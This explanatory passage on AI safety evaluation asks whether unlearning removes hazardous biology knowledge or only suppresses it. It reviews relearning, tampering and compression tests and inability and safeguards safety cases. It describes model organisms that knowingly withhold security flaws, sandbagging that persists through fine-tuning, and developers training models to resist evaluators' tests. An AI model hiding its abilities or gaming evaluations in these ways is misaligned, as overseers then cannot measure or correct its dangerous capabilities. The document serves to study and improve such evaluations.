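Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) took up the second problem in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They argue that if a test model's hidden knowledge is easy to elicit, success against it shows little about the method used. They wanted a model that withholds only what a weaker overseer would also miss, keeps withholding under pressure, and demonstrably still has the knowledge. The models' task was to find security flaws in computer code. The table shows the share of hard flaws each model reported.

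| Treatment | Unmodified model | Password-locked model | Sturdier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 71% | 1% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of questioning by another model | 77% | 39% | 0% |
| Brief training on unrelated chat | 32% | 31% | 3% |

Training on unrelated chat lowered the unmodified model's score from 71% to 32%. The password-locked model ended up with almost the same score, so the training seems to have removed its lock completely. Oak's lock had survived training on other tasks, but that training used a single example, and Oak's condition was narrower.

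The sturdier model resisted unrelated training for much longer. It still reported at most 14% of the hard flaws after 384 steps, six times as many as in the table, and returned to normal behaviour at 512. Finke and colleagues knew most of the methods they would use against the model when they trained it, and they acknowledge that stronger methods may still succeed. Unlike an unlearned model, it names the flaw in its private reasoning before leaving it out of the answer, so its makers can confirm that it still has the knowledge. In that reasoning, it treats the withholding as a policy to follow, not as part of a larger scheme.

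Part of its resistance came from TAR, the tamper-resistance method that Jang and colleagues had tested as a form of unlearning. Developers use such methods to keep dangerous knowledge from returning when someone retrains a model, but here TAR protected knowledge that the model demonstrably still had. If an evaluator briefly retrains an unlearned model and the knowledge doesn't return, it may therefore have been removed, or it may have been suppressed in a way that resists brief retraining. Suppression of this kind is more likely if the developer used a tamper-resistance method.

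## Retraining unlearned models to see what comes back

In a relearning test, an evaluator trains an unlearned model a little further and measures how much of the missing knowledge returns. This is the main alternative to questioning the model, and it still works when the model imitates ignorance well.

The test measures how much training it takes to recover the knowledge, but the result means little without a comparison to a model that never had it. Suppose the unlearned model's score rises by 20 points after 1,000 training steps. If such a comparison model would gain only 2 points from the same training, the unlearned model probably still had most of the knowledge before retraining. If the comparison model would also gain 20, the retraining may have taught the unlearned model biology that was new to it. The oracle provided this comparison in the oracle-matching experiment, but many relearning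 tests of ordinary unlearning methods have no such control.

### Eight methods after brief retraining

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods, including ELM. They used each method to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions per method from different stages of the process. One publicly available model brought the total to 65. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five ways of searching for prompts and six kinds of tampering. Tampering changes a model's weights or internal activity instead of its input, for example by briefly training the model further.

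To rank the methods, they gave each model an unlearning score:

score = (points lost on WMDP − points lost in general ability) / (original WMDP score − 25).

A model scores 1 if it drops to chance on WMDP and keeps all its general ability, and the original model scores 0. The original model got 70% on WMDP, which is 45 points above chance. ELM lost 46 points on WMDP and about 3.3 in general ability, so its score is (46 − 3.3) / 45, or about 0.95. Only representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breakers, scored higher, at 0.96.

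| Model | WMDP biology | After best prompt attack | After best tampering | Writing quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

The three methods left out of the table ended at 64% or 65% after tampering. Every method that preserved general ability regained more than 30 points within 16 training steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step added more than 25 points. ELM had the lowest score before any attack and the highest afterwards, one point above the original model. Prompts had raised its score only to 38%, so an evaluator limited to prompts would have missed most of the knowledge left in the model. TAR resisted tampering, but the model's writing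 was so poor that Che and colleagues give the method little credit for this.

This comparison lacks a control model that never knew the subject, and some of the training used text from the hazardous collection itself, so a few of the regained points could reflect new learning. It is unlikely that most of them do, because the training used at most 128 passages, which is too few to teach a model a field.

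### What retraining predicts about prompts

Che and colleagues defend retraining tests even for a model that outsiders can only prompt, not retrain. They cite the engineering principle that builders should test a structure under more stress than they expect it to bear. Evaluators can never try every prompt, so they need some way to estimate what an undiscovered one might bring out.

The five prompt attacks stood in for undiscovered ones, because no one had used them in making the models. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of retraining on biology text recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also ran its own prompt attack, which it kept secret from the rest of the team, and retraining matched or beat it on 60 models. A score after retraining is therefore a fairly reliable upper estimate of what prompts can recover, but not a limit, because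 the secret attack recovered more on five of the 65 models.

It is also a loose estimate. Prompts got 28% out of the model with representation rerouting, and tampering got 66%. Someone deciding whether to put that model behind a monitored service could reasonably think that 66% overstates the danger. Across models, the success of milder tampering, such as training on ordinary Wikipedia text, matched the success of prompts more closely. Adding tampering results to a statistical forecast of the worst prompt attack improved its correlation with the outcome from 0.77 to 0.83, a useful but modest gain. All 65 models were made from the same original model, so other model families may behave differently.

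### Ten passages that could not have taught the answers

One way to rule out new learning is to retrain on text that does not contain the answers. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* did this with ten passages from the material that unlearning was supposed to preserve, which is deliberately kept separate from the hazardous material. The study included models produced by two unlearning methods and a model trained only to refuse questions on the hazardous subject.

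| Zephyr-7B version | WMDP biology | After ten passages | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |

The original model scored 64.4%. General ability changed by less than two points, and with 1,000 passages all three versions recovered completely. The study calls the passages unrelated, which is a slight overstatement, since they include general biology and share vocabulary with the test. But ten passages of general biology cannot contain the answers to hundreds of specialised questions.

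Li and colleagues had proposed unlearning as a sturdier safeguard than refusal, but in this test retraining reversed their own method, RMU, more completely than it reversed refusal training. Changing the RMU model's internal activity, without any training, also brought its score to 64.7%. Because a model can't learn anything new without training, this is about the strongest evidence such tests can give that RMU suppressed this model's knowledge rather than removing it.

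Deeb and Roger account for new learning in a similar way, by retraining on some facts and testing on unrelated ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that they found recovery rates above 88%. A control model is still worth having, because training can raise a score without adding or uncovering any knowledge, as it did for benign models in the auditing game.

### Models that never learned the subject

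The best available controls are the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch on filtered text. They also trained one model on the full collection. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, the researchers removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of keywords about biological threats, which was about 8% of the documents. For a milder version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

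O'Brien's team also found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. A model that has learned how people write exam questions can therefore score well above the chance score of 25% without knowing any virology. The team used two stricter versions of the benchmark. One dropped the questions that three other models all guessed correctly from the options alone, which left 868. The other measures how much probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the other options.

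For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breakers to the model trained on unfiltered data. On the stricter multiple-choice questions, it scored lower than the models trained on filtered data. An evaluator who ranked the models by score would have judged it the most ignorant, even though it had been trained on the subject.

The order reversed when the researchers retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The circuit breakers soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The Wikipedia text contains little information about biological threats, so the knowledge that returned must already have been in the weights. The filtered models' unchanged scores also show that general training does not raise the score of a model with no knowledge to recover.

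Training on hazardous biology text is a harder test, because that text does teach the subject. The filtered models resisted it for 10,000 steps, but O'Brien and colleagues do not consider that a large number in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can easily run several thousand more. The researchers suspect that obtaining good training text would be harder. The public collection they used has 24,453 documents on fairly harmless proxy subjects, and a truly dangerous one would take expertise to assemble.

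### Reading three curves together

The example below uses invented numbers to show how an evaluator could read a relearning test. It compares an original model that learned hazardous biology, an unlearned model produced by applying unlearning to the original, and a filtered model that had not been trained on the material before the test. All three receive the same further training on the subject, and the table gives their percentage scores during that training.

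| Training steps | Original | Unlearned | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 26 | 26 |
| 16 | 65 | 55 | 27 |
| 500 | 66 | 63 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 67 | 42 |

Before retraining, the unlearned and filtered models score the same. After 16 steps, the unlearned model is 28 points ahead, which indicates suppression because both models have had the same chance to learn. The filtered model rises from 26 to 42 by the end of the run, which shows how much new learning and test practice can add. Up to 16 points of the unlearned model's 41-point gain over the whole run could have the same cause.

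At 16 steps, the unlearned model is still 10 points below the original. Unlearning may have removed the missing knowledge, or more training may be needed to recover it. By 10,000 steps the gap has nearly closed, but the model could have learned the material afresh by then, so the early part of the curve is more informative.

One number can combine the three curves. If O, U and F are the scores of the original, unlearned and filtered models after t steps, then

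R(t) = [U(t) − F(t)] / [O(t) − F(t)].

R is 0 when the unlearned model scores like the ignorant one and 1 when it scores like the original. Here it rises from 0 before training to 0.74 after 16 steps and 0.96 at the end. If the unlearned model had followed the filtered curve to 42%, R would have stayed at 0, but an evaluator without the control might well have reported that 16 points of dangerous knowledge had returned.

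Real filtered models are imperfect controls. A keyword filter also removes harmless biology, so a filtered model may learn slowly partly because it lacks the background. If so, the 28-point gap overstates the suppression. A rise in score also doesn't always reflect knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting this to make them more resistant, but the models' scores often went up. The false documents could not have taught the models the right answers. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models use cues in the questions.

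A large commercial model has no oracle and no counterpart trained on filtered data. Evaluators could use a smaller filtered model as a rough guide, but a larger one might learn at a different pace. Even without a control, they can retrain the commercial model on text that omits the answers.

### When the answer is in the prompt

Even a model that is really ignorant of a subject can use information that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An AI system that can search the web might therefore help with a subject its model was never trained on. The researchers point out that the user could run the same search, so the extra help may be limited.

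The models with circuit breakers did badly even when the answer was in the prompt. A competent reader who didn't know the subject would have copied it out, so failing an open-book question suggests that training is interfering with how the model handles the subject. It does not show that the model has the knowledge, because filtered models, which lacked it, failed in the same way when circuit breakers were added.

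Using both safeguards protects against more attacks than using either alone, but no combination withstood an attack that used both retraining and the abstracts. In its own service, a company could make use of the weakness by keeping a library of sensitive material and letting the model consult it only for trusted users.

### The form of the retraining text

Which knowledge returns depends on the text an evaluator retrains on, and the subject of that text may matter less than one would expect. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then unlearned those about ten of them. They tested whether retraining would make the model give those ten authors' full names again. One set of retraining text contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions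 about the full names of different authors.

The second set brought back far more. In one comparison, the full-name questions about strangers worked after a few training steps. The questions about the same authors recovered nothing even after many, although the printed example contains the author's name. The researchers measured similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another. On a scale where identical sentences score 1, the full-name questions averaged 0.45 against the test questions, and the questions about the same authors averaged 0.23. Training on text of the same form also changed the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten answers would have.

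Earlier work had found that retraining restored more of the lost knowledge when the text was closer to the subject the model had been made to forget. Yoon and colleagues attribute much of that result to the amount of training, since the datasets differed in size and larger ones meant more steps. When the number of steps was equal, the advantage mostly disappeared. For a model made to forget Harry Potter, even meaningless "lorem ipsum" text restored about as much as text about the books.

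Retraining on the wrong kind of text could therefore miss suppressed knowledge. If an evaluator retrains a model on textbook chapters and the knowledge doesn't return, exam questions on another subject might still bring it back. Training on the wrong task also failed with Oak in the auditing game. But the clearest evidence here concerns invented authors, whom the model learned about late in training and in a rigid question format. The form of the retraining text may matter less for biology that a model learned from thousands of varied documents.

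As a remedy, the same study suggests paraphrasing the material in many ways before unlearning it. Unlearning then worked faster, and less came back after retraining. Paraphrasing may help remove more of the knowledge, or only suppress it across more kinds of sentence.

### Compressing the weights

Companies often compress a model before release to save memory. As a test, compression has an advantage over retraining because it teaches the model nothing. Four-bit compression rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that common unlearning methods make changes to individual weights that are 47 to 828 times smaller than the smallest gap between levels. Most weights therefore round to the same value they would have had without unlearning.

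In Sadhu and colleagues' experiments on hazardous biology, models that had really forgotten the material regained at most about five to seven points after this rounding. One might expect rounding to undo unlearning altogether, and they cite an earlier study that reported up to 83% recovery. Averaging may explain why the effect was so small. If unlearning moves a weight by 1/400 of the distance between rounding levels, only about one weight in 400 will round differently, but that weight will move 400 times as far as unlearning had moved it. Over billions of weights, the total change could be about the same as it was before rounding.

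Other methods survived compression because they had barely lowered scores in the first place. In a set of 94 experiments, the ones whose scores held steady under compression had an average initial drop of only 1.6 points. Compression is therefore a weak test on its own, because a return of knowledge would be good evidence of suppression, but no return would be only weak evidence against it.

Sadhu and colleagues propose a method that changes fewer weights and makes each change large enough to survive rounding. Compressing a model trained this way lowered its score on hazardous biology by another four points. Such a model is bound to do well on a compression test whether or not the knowledge is gone, so the team also checks whether the parts of the network that used to produce the answers still do.

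### Moving knowledge into parts that can be cut out

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to remove hazardous knowledge by deleting the parts of the model that hold it. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The method adds eight new experts to every layer and trains the model to send hazardous material to them and everything else to the old ones. The developer then deletes the new experts from the public version and can keep the full version for authorised users.

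The headline result is for Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters. Its WMDP biology score fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, and after further training on 250 million tokens it was still only 42.8%. An RMU version rose from 44.1% to 78.3% under the same training. But in the headline experiment the new experts were present during the further training, and the developers deleted them afterwards. Someone who downloads the public model has to train it without them. Jin and colleagues report that case as well:

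| WMDP biology score | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same model after further training | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

Deleting the experts lowered the score by only 9 to 20 points, and RMU caused the rest of the drop. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, further training restored the score almost exactly to its level before RMU. The training text had no life-science sections, so new learning is unlikely to explain the recovery. This suggests that in Qwen3.5, RMU had suppressed about 30 points' worth of knowledge and deletion had removed about 20. In Gemma 4, some of RMU's effect remained after further training.

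The new experts do seem to have held the knowledge that deletion removed. Deleting the same number of ordinary experts from Intern-S2 left its score at 78.9%, close to the 79.4% before deletion. Putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. A developer using this method can therefore identify the parameters it has withheld, which RMU and ELM do not allow. The developer cannot yet claim that the public model lacks knowledge of the subject, since a score of 63% after training on unrelated text is far above chance. This experiment did not test how quickly training on hazardous biology would restore the last 20 points.

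### Training a model to pass the relearning test

As relearning tests become common, developers will design methods to pass them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* starts from an account of why retraining works so fast. When a model reads text on a subject, its internal activity varies a lot along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the few shared directions, and retraining soon changes them back. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that retraining reverses along one direction is

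1 − exp(−c · σ² · T),

where σ² is how much the activity varies along that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. Take c · T = 3. A shared direction with σ² = 1 is 95% reversed, and a minor one with σ² = 0.01 is 3% reversed. Reversing the minor one to 95% would take 100 times as many steps.

The proposed method therefore leaves the shared directions out of the unlearning objective and works on the minor ones. The researchers retrained the models on 80% of the material and tested them on the remaining 20%. On biology, retraining raised the score from 26.7% to 49.8% with plain RMU, but only from 22.8% to 26.4%, about chance, with the best combination of methods. General ability hardly changed. An older technique in the combination accounts for much of that result, since it held the score to 29.7% by itself. The new method made a larger difference on cybersecurity,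 where it lowered the score after retraining from 37.2% to 31.6%.

A model that scores at chance after retraining hardly needs a control for comparison, since a model without the knowledge could not do much worse. But another kind of retraining might raise the score. Under the formula, recovery is slow because of where the unlearning happened, not because the knowledge is absent. The researchers add that minor directions carry details specific to each text, which training on other texts cannot rebuild. If that is right, and no other part of the network keeps a copy, the details may be gone. The researchers leave jailbreaks and compression to future work, and either could reveal a surviving copy.

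TAR is a reason not to take such resistance at face value. Its training simulates retraining attacks and rewards the model for withstanding them. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, only one of nine retraining attempts raised its score by more than 10 points. But O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because earlier studies had found that it resisted retraining poorly and damaged general ability. Finke and colleagues used it to protect knowledge that their model still had.

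Optimising against a relearning test is still less troubling than optimising against a questionnaire. An attacker with the weights also has to retrain the model, so a method that makes every kind of retraining difficult protects against misuse, whatever knowledge is left in the weights. But if a developer trains against the evaluator's retraining method, an attacker who uses a different one may still recover that knowledge.

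Optimising a model to resist retraining would ruin the test mainly as a way of clearing a model, which is how a developer would most like to use it. In the earlier invented figures, quick recovery has a 90% chance under suppression and a 5% chance under removal. If the odds were even before the test and nothing returns, they then favour removal by 95 to 10, or 9.5 to 1. If a resistance method cuts the chance of quick recovery under suppression to 30%, the same result favours removal by only 95 to 70, or about 1.4 to 1. A quick recovery would still favour suppression by 30 to 5, or 6 to 1.

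Evaluators can reduce this problem by keeping their retraining text secret, as the AI Security Institute did with its prompts, and by varying the text's form as well as its subject. The problem affects filtered models less because nobody trained them to resist retraining. If they learn the subject slowly during retraining, the most likely explanation is that they had not learned it before.

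## An inability safety case applied to an unlearned model

Even after careful retraining, someone has to turn the evaluators' results into an argument for or against releasing the model. The inability template by Goemans and colleagues concerns cyberattacks, but most of its steps also apply to biology. It covers evaluators who don't try hard enough and models that underperform on purpose, but it doesn't clearly cover models trained by their developers to underperform.

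### How a safety case fits together

Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. In the format that Goemans and colleagues use, a claim is a statement about the world, such as that an AI system cannot help a beginner attack a power grid. That claim is too broad to test, so an argument supports it with narrower ones. The argument can split the claim into parts, such as one for each kind of attack, or replace it with a claim about something similar that is easier to measure, such as a score on practice exercises. Either step can go wrong, so each needs a side-claim, either that the parts cover everything or that the exercises resemble the real task.

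Evidence supports the narrowest claims and ranges from test results to expert opinion. A defeater is a reason a claim might fail even though the evidence for it is genuine. Goemans and colleagues label each element with a letter for its type (C for claim, E for evidence, D for defeater) and a number for its level. An x marks a side-claim, so C7.x is a side-claim at the seventh level.

To see how the template handles unlearning, imagine a language model called Heron. It scored 80% on the WMDP biology questions before unlearning and 33% afterwards, and its general knowledge barely changed. The developer's experts have decided that a model scoring below 60% could not give a novice serious help. (All these figures are invented, and a real case would need more than one multiple-choice test.)

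| Step | Cyber template | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model (C3.1) | The system cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice | Heron cannot raise a novice to the level of a junior biologist |
| Proxy task (C4.1) | The system stays below the apprentice's score on exercises in finding software flaws | Heron stays below 60% on WMDP biology |
| Adequacy of the proxy (C5.1, C5.2) | The exercises and the threshold reflect real ability | The questions and the 60% mark reflect real ability |
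| Evaluation setup (C6.1) | For example, an automated test with human oversight | An automated test |
| Result (C7.1) | The system scored below the threshold | Heron scored 33% |
| Elicitation (C7.x) | The test brought out the system's full relevant ability | The test brought out Heron's full relevant ability |

Unlearning is already a problem at C5.1. In ordinary models, WMDP scores and dangerous ability tend to rise together because both come from learning the same subject. Training that aims at a low WMDP score can lower the score without lowering the ability. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks that the system does badly. A developer who uses unlearning can get the same poor results by making the system do badly on the tasks already chosen.

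### From the result to the claim of full elicitation

C7.1 is true and easy to support. A score of 33% on a thousand questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and an independent reviewer who repeats the test will get nearly the same result. But if unlearning only suppressed Heron's knowledge, C7.x is false, because the test did not bring out what the model can do.

Goemans and colleagues split C7.x into two claims. One of them, C8.1, rules out what they call prosaic underelicitation, which in their main text means that evaluators were not rigorous enough. Suppose Heron's evaluators spent months on prompts, worked examples and tools. They also documented everything, passed an audit of their procedures (E8.1) and kept up with new elicitation techniques (E8.2). C8.1 is then true on this reading, even though Heron's score still understates its ability.

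The appendix instead defines elicitation as falling short if it does less than the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably do. If an attacker could retrain Heron and the evaluators did not, C8.1 is false however hard they worked. This definition handles suppression better, but it depends on which attacker the evaluators have in mind. The template's technical non-expert has up to $1,000, several weeks and access to commercial AI models, and evaluators might reasonably assume that such a person would not retrain a model. But once anyone can download the weights, one skilled person can retrain Heron and publish the result, and the non-expert only has to download it. For an open model, evaluators should match the most capable person likely to share a retrained version.

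C8.2 rules out sandbagging in the strict sense that Finke and colleagues and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* also use. Heron has no motive to underperform, so C8.2 is true. Evaluators might find good evidence for it, such as written reasoning with no sign of a plan, but the absence of a plan has no bearing on whether Heron still has the knowledge.

At least on the main text's reading, both claims can therefore be true while C7.x is false. The gap is in C8.x, the side-claim that poor elicitation and sandbagging are the only key sources of error. Goemans and colleagues say they assume C8.x without evidence, and Heron is a counterexample.

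They also suggest that future safety cases could give each claim a probability, which would show how much this assumption matters. Suppose C7.1 has a 99% chance of being true, C8.1 90% and C8.2 98%, and the three are independent. If C8.x is certain, the chance that all the claims hold is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 87%. If there is an even chance that unlearning only suppressed the knowledge, C8.x can be at most 50% likely, and the total falls to at most about 44%. More evidence for the other claims could not raise the total above 50%.

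Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives a longer list of reasons why models might underperform, including sandbagging, a lingering aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating people. A model with that last habit does a task as a person would, even if it could do better. ELM deliberately trains a similar habit into a model, with a novice as the person to imitate.

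One repair would be to add a third claim, alongside C8.1 and C8.2, that no training has kept the ability out of the model's answers while leaving it in the weights. The evidence could include the model's training history, a relearning test with a control model, and results from before unlearning. An obvious defeater is that the developer may have trained the model to resist the relearning test.

### What fine-tuning can show

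One element already in the template, E8.3, could reveal suppression in Heron. It is evidence that evaluators fine-tuned the system, that is, trained it further on examples of the task done well. Suppose a few steps of fine-tuning on correct answers to some biology questions raise Heron's score on unrelated ones from 33% to 74%. C7.x then fails, so a developer who follows the template carefully could detect suppression even if they had no term for it.

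But Redwood Research says the fine-tuning has to meet three conditions. The training tasks must include the kind on which the model underperforms, the training must penalise underperformance, and underperformance must disappear when penalised. Evaluators who fine-tuned Heron on programming tasks could truthfully report that they had fine-tuned it and still miss its biology capability. Having few tasks can also cause problems. With only ten dangerous tasks, half for training and half for testing, a model might underperform on a single task that happens to be in the test half. Training on the five training tasks would then leave the problem in place.

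D8.2 covers several ways fine-tuning can fall short. A government might have better examples than the evaluators, the model might be unable to learn from the examples it gets, or what it learns might not carry over to new cases. D8.2 is the template's closest existing defeater to trained suppression. Retraining text in the wrong form can leave suppressed knowledge hidden, and tamper-resistant training can slow its return.

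Without a control model, evaluators may not know whether fine-tuning recovered the knowledge or taught it. For a decision about release, though, the effort that fine-tuning takes may matter more than whether the knowledge was already there. If an attacker would have to teach Heron the subject from the beginning, they could do the same with any comparable public model, so releasing Heron would add little risk.

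Defeater D8.3 is that a scheming model might hide its ability even during fine-tuning. Goemans and colleagues thought this would take a sudden jump in capabilities, which evaluators could look for by comparing each new model with the trend of its predecessors. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) reported no evidence that models can keep sandbagging through fine-tuning on a task, but called for direct tests. In later experiments, models kept much of their underperformance when they could tell training from deployment, although the training relied on weak models as teachers rather than on reliable answers. The defeater is therefore more likely than it seemed in 2024.

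None of this requires a jump in Heron's abilities, since the developer can make the model resistant to retraining. Comparing Heron with its predecessors would not help much either, because its biology score would be far below the trend whether unlearning had removed the knowledge or only suppressed it.

### Whether unlearning is a safeguard

An inability argument cannot rely on safeguards, which Goemans and colleagues define as technical or social mechanisms designed to prevent or manage risks from deployment. Developers use unlearning on dangerous subjects for that purpose, so it counts as a safeguard and the argument has to hold without it. Heron scores 80% without unlearning, so the argument fails.

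However, this definition is too broad. Developers also filter training data to prevent risks, and it makes little sense to ask what a filtered model could do without the filtering, because a model trained on the unfiltered data would be a different model, which an attacker would have to build.

A better test is whether someone who has the model can disable the mechanism, and how difficult that is. Anyone running the model can switch off an output filter. Brief retraining usually undoes refusal training, and it largely undid most of the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues compared. Suppression therefore counts as a safeguard under this test. If the knowledge has actually been removed, there is no mechanism to disable and the attacker has to teach the model the subject, so removal counts as a fact about the model.

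*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction. It reserves the inability case for models that lack the dangerous capability. It lists training that suppresses a capability, along with monitoring and restricted access, among the measures for models that have it.

Refusal training changes a model's weights, but nobody would call a model incapable because it refuses. So a defender of unlearning can't show inability just by arguing that suppression also changes the weights and is therefore as much a fact about the model as anything else.

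Since the effort needed to restore a capability is a matter of degree, one model can need both kinds of argument. Jin and colleagues had deleted experts from a Qwen3.5 model, and its score returned to 63% after further training undid the effect of RMU. A developer could use a figure of at least 63% in an inability argument and treat RMU's further reduction as a safeguard. More generally, an inability argument should use the model's score after evaluators have undone as much of the unlearning as they can.

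### When the facts are gone but the ability is not

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, agree that common methods "mask rather than eliminate capabilities". They add that even eliminating the targeted knowledge might not eliminate the capability, because a capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless. A model that has forgotten a particular way of breaking into a computer might work it out again from ordinary programming concepts.

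Heron's inability argument therefore requires removing the facts, but that may not be enough. WMDP mainly tests what a model knows, so a low score could be genuine and still be weak evidence about what the model could work out with time and tools. Practical exercises like those in the cyber template test this better. Barez and colleagues offer a survey and an argument rather than an experiment, so it remains unclear how often models rebuild lost capabilities. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained kept their low scores, but they were much weaker reasoners than today's leading models.

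Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning is better suited to deleting specific data, for example to protect privacy, than to controlling capabilities. They want it to be one part of a broader set of protections. A developer can still use suppression in this way, as long as they don't present suppression as inability.

### An argument from safeguards

A developer who cannot claim that Heron is incapable may still be able to show that its safeguards are good enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, make this argument for an AI assistant that people use through a company's service. They start with a model that tests have shown to be dangerous without safeguards, and they say this makes an inability case impossible.

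The developer first estimates how much harm people could do both without the assistant and with an unprotected version that answers every request. A red team then tries to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how long this takes. The developer combines these figures in a mathematical model to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up and how much risk remains.

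As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a harmful project would take a novice 100 weeks alone and 40 weeks with the unprotected Heron. If getting around the safeguards adds 50 weeks, the project takes 90 weeks, and the protected Heron saves the novice 10 weeks instead of 60. Suppression can contribute to those 50 weeks alongside account bans and filters, and the developer doesn't have to show that any knowledge is gone.

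Imitated ignorance might even work better than refusal here. An attacker who is refused knows to try another prompt, but one who gets a fluent wrong answer may lose weeks before noticing the mistake. The red team would need graders who know the subject, because otherwise it could mistake such an answer for a success.

The argument also depends on the developer continuing to search for weaknesses after release and being able to fix them, or restrict access, before the risk exceeds the agreed limit. Clymer and colleagues use one month as an example reaction time. If the weights are open, the developer cannot fix or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Once somebody publishes a retrained Heron, everyone else can get around the original model's suppression with almost no effort or expense.

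### Hidden ability and misuse

Goemans and colleagues remark that sandbagging is less relevant in a safety case that deals only with misuse. They don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a model hiding its ability from everyone also hides it from attackers, and evaluators who match an attacker's effort should find any ability the attacker could.

Redwood Research makes a distinction that helps to test this remark, between what people can extract from a model by prompting or retraining it and the dangerous performance that deployment could trigger because real use differs from the test. To put an upper limit on what people can extract, evaluators have a red team stand in for the attackers, and the main question is whether the team is at least as skilled and well equipped. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, probably outmatch the lone terrorists they represent. A stronger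 red team isn't enough to put an upper limit on what deployment could trigger, because evaluators have to consider how the model might behave under conditions they did not create.

A strategic sandbagger is mainly a problem of the latter kind. The remark by Goemans and colleagues is reasonable if the model also hides its ability from users. But a model that holds back only when it suspects a test may help an attacker after release without any special effort by the attacker, and sandbagging then matters a great deal for misuse.

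Trained suppression is dangerous mainly because someone could retrain Heron to recover the suppressed knowledge and misuse it, not because Heron is strategically hiding that knowledge until its release. A safety case limited to misuse therefore has to take suppression seriously, even if it can set strategic sandbagging aside. Suppressed knowledge can also surface by accident during deployment. An irrelevant change to the prompt was enough to bring it out in the ELM version of Zephyr-7B, and a user might make a similar change by chance.

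Redwood Research adds that a red team can represent today's attackers but not the whole research community's future progress. A developer who keeps Heron's weights secure can repeat the tests as methods improve, but one who publishes the weights has to predict how well people will be able to retrain the model years later.

### Testing the model from before unlearning

A developer can also test a copy of the model from before unlearning. If that checkpoint stays below the danger threshold after thorough elicitation, the inability argument holds for it. It almost certainly holds for the unlearned model too, since unlearning doesn't teach dangerous biology. It then makes no difference whether the knowledge was removed or suppressed. (If the developer trains the model further after unlearning, the final version needs its own test, because that training could add ability.)

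Heron's checkpoint scored 80%, well above the 60% threshold, so the test doesn't clear Heron. The decision therefore depends entirely on unlearning, which accounts for a drop of 47 points. For open weights, 80% is a sensible first estimate of what an attacker could recover. Retraining fully restored the original score of the ELM model that Che and colleagues tested.

If the developer keeps the checkpoint, a thief could steal it instead of the unlearned model and would have no unlearning to undo. The developer therefore has to guard it as a dangerous model or delete it, but deleting it would deprive later auditors of their best evidence. Outside testers depend on the developer for access to the right version.

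### Users who cannot reach the weights

Most users can only send prompts. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, prompts added 14 points to the ELM model's score, far less than tampering did. If Heron behaved similarly, prompts would leave its score below 60%, and a company might reasonably offer it through a monitored service.

That reasoning supports a claim that Heron is safe given its safeguards, which include restricted access. It does not apply to open weights. Barez and colleagues point out that it can also fail for private models if the company lets customers fine-tune them. It fails completely if the weights are stolen, so the safety case also needs a claim that the developer can prevent theft. A true inability argument would not need that claim, because a thief would gain only a model that lacks the dangerous capability.

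Outside testers who can only send prompts have the same access to Heron as ordinary users. If the testers are skilled and have enough time, they can check whether users are likely to recover the knowledge, but they cannot establish that Heron lacks it.

### Leaving a safety margin

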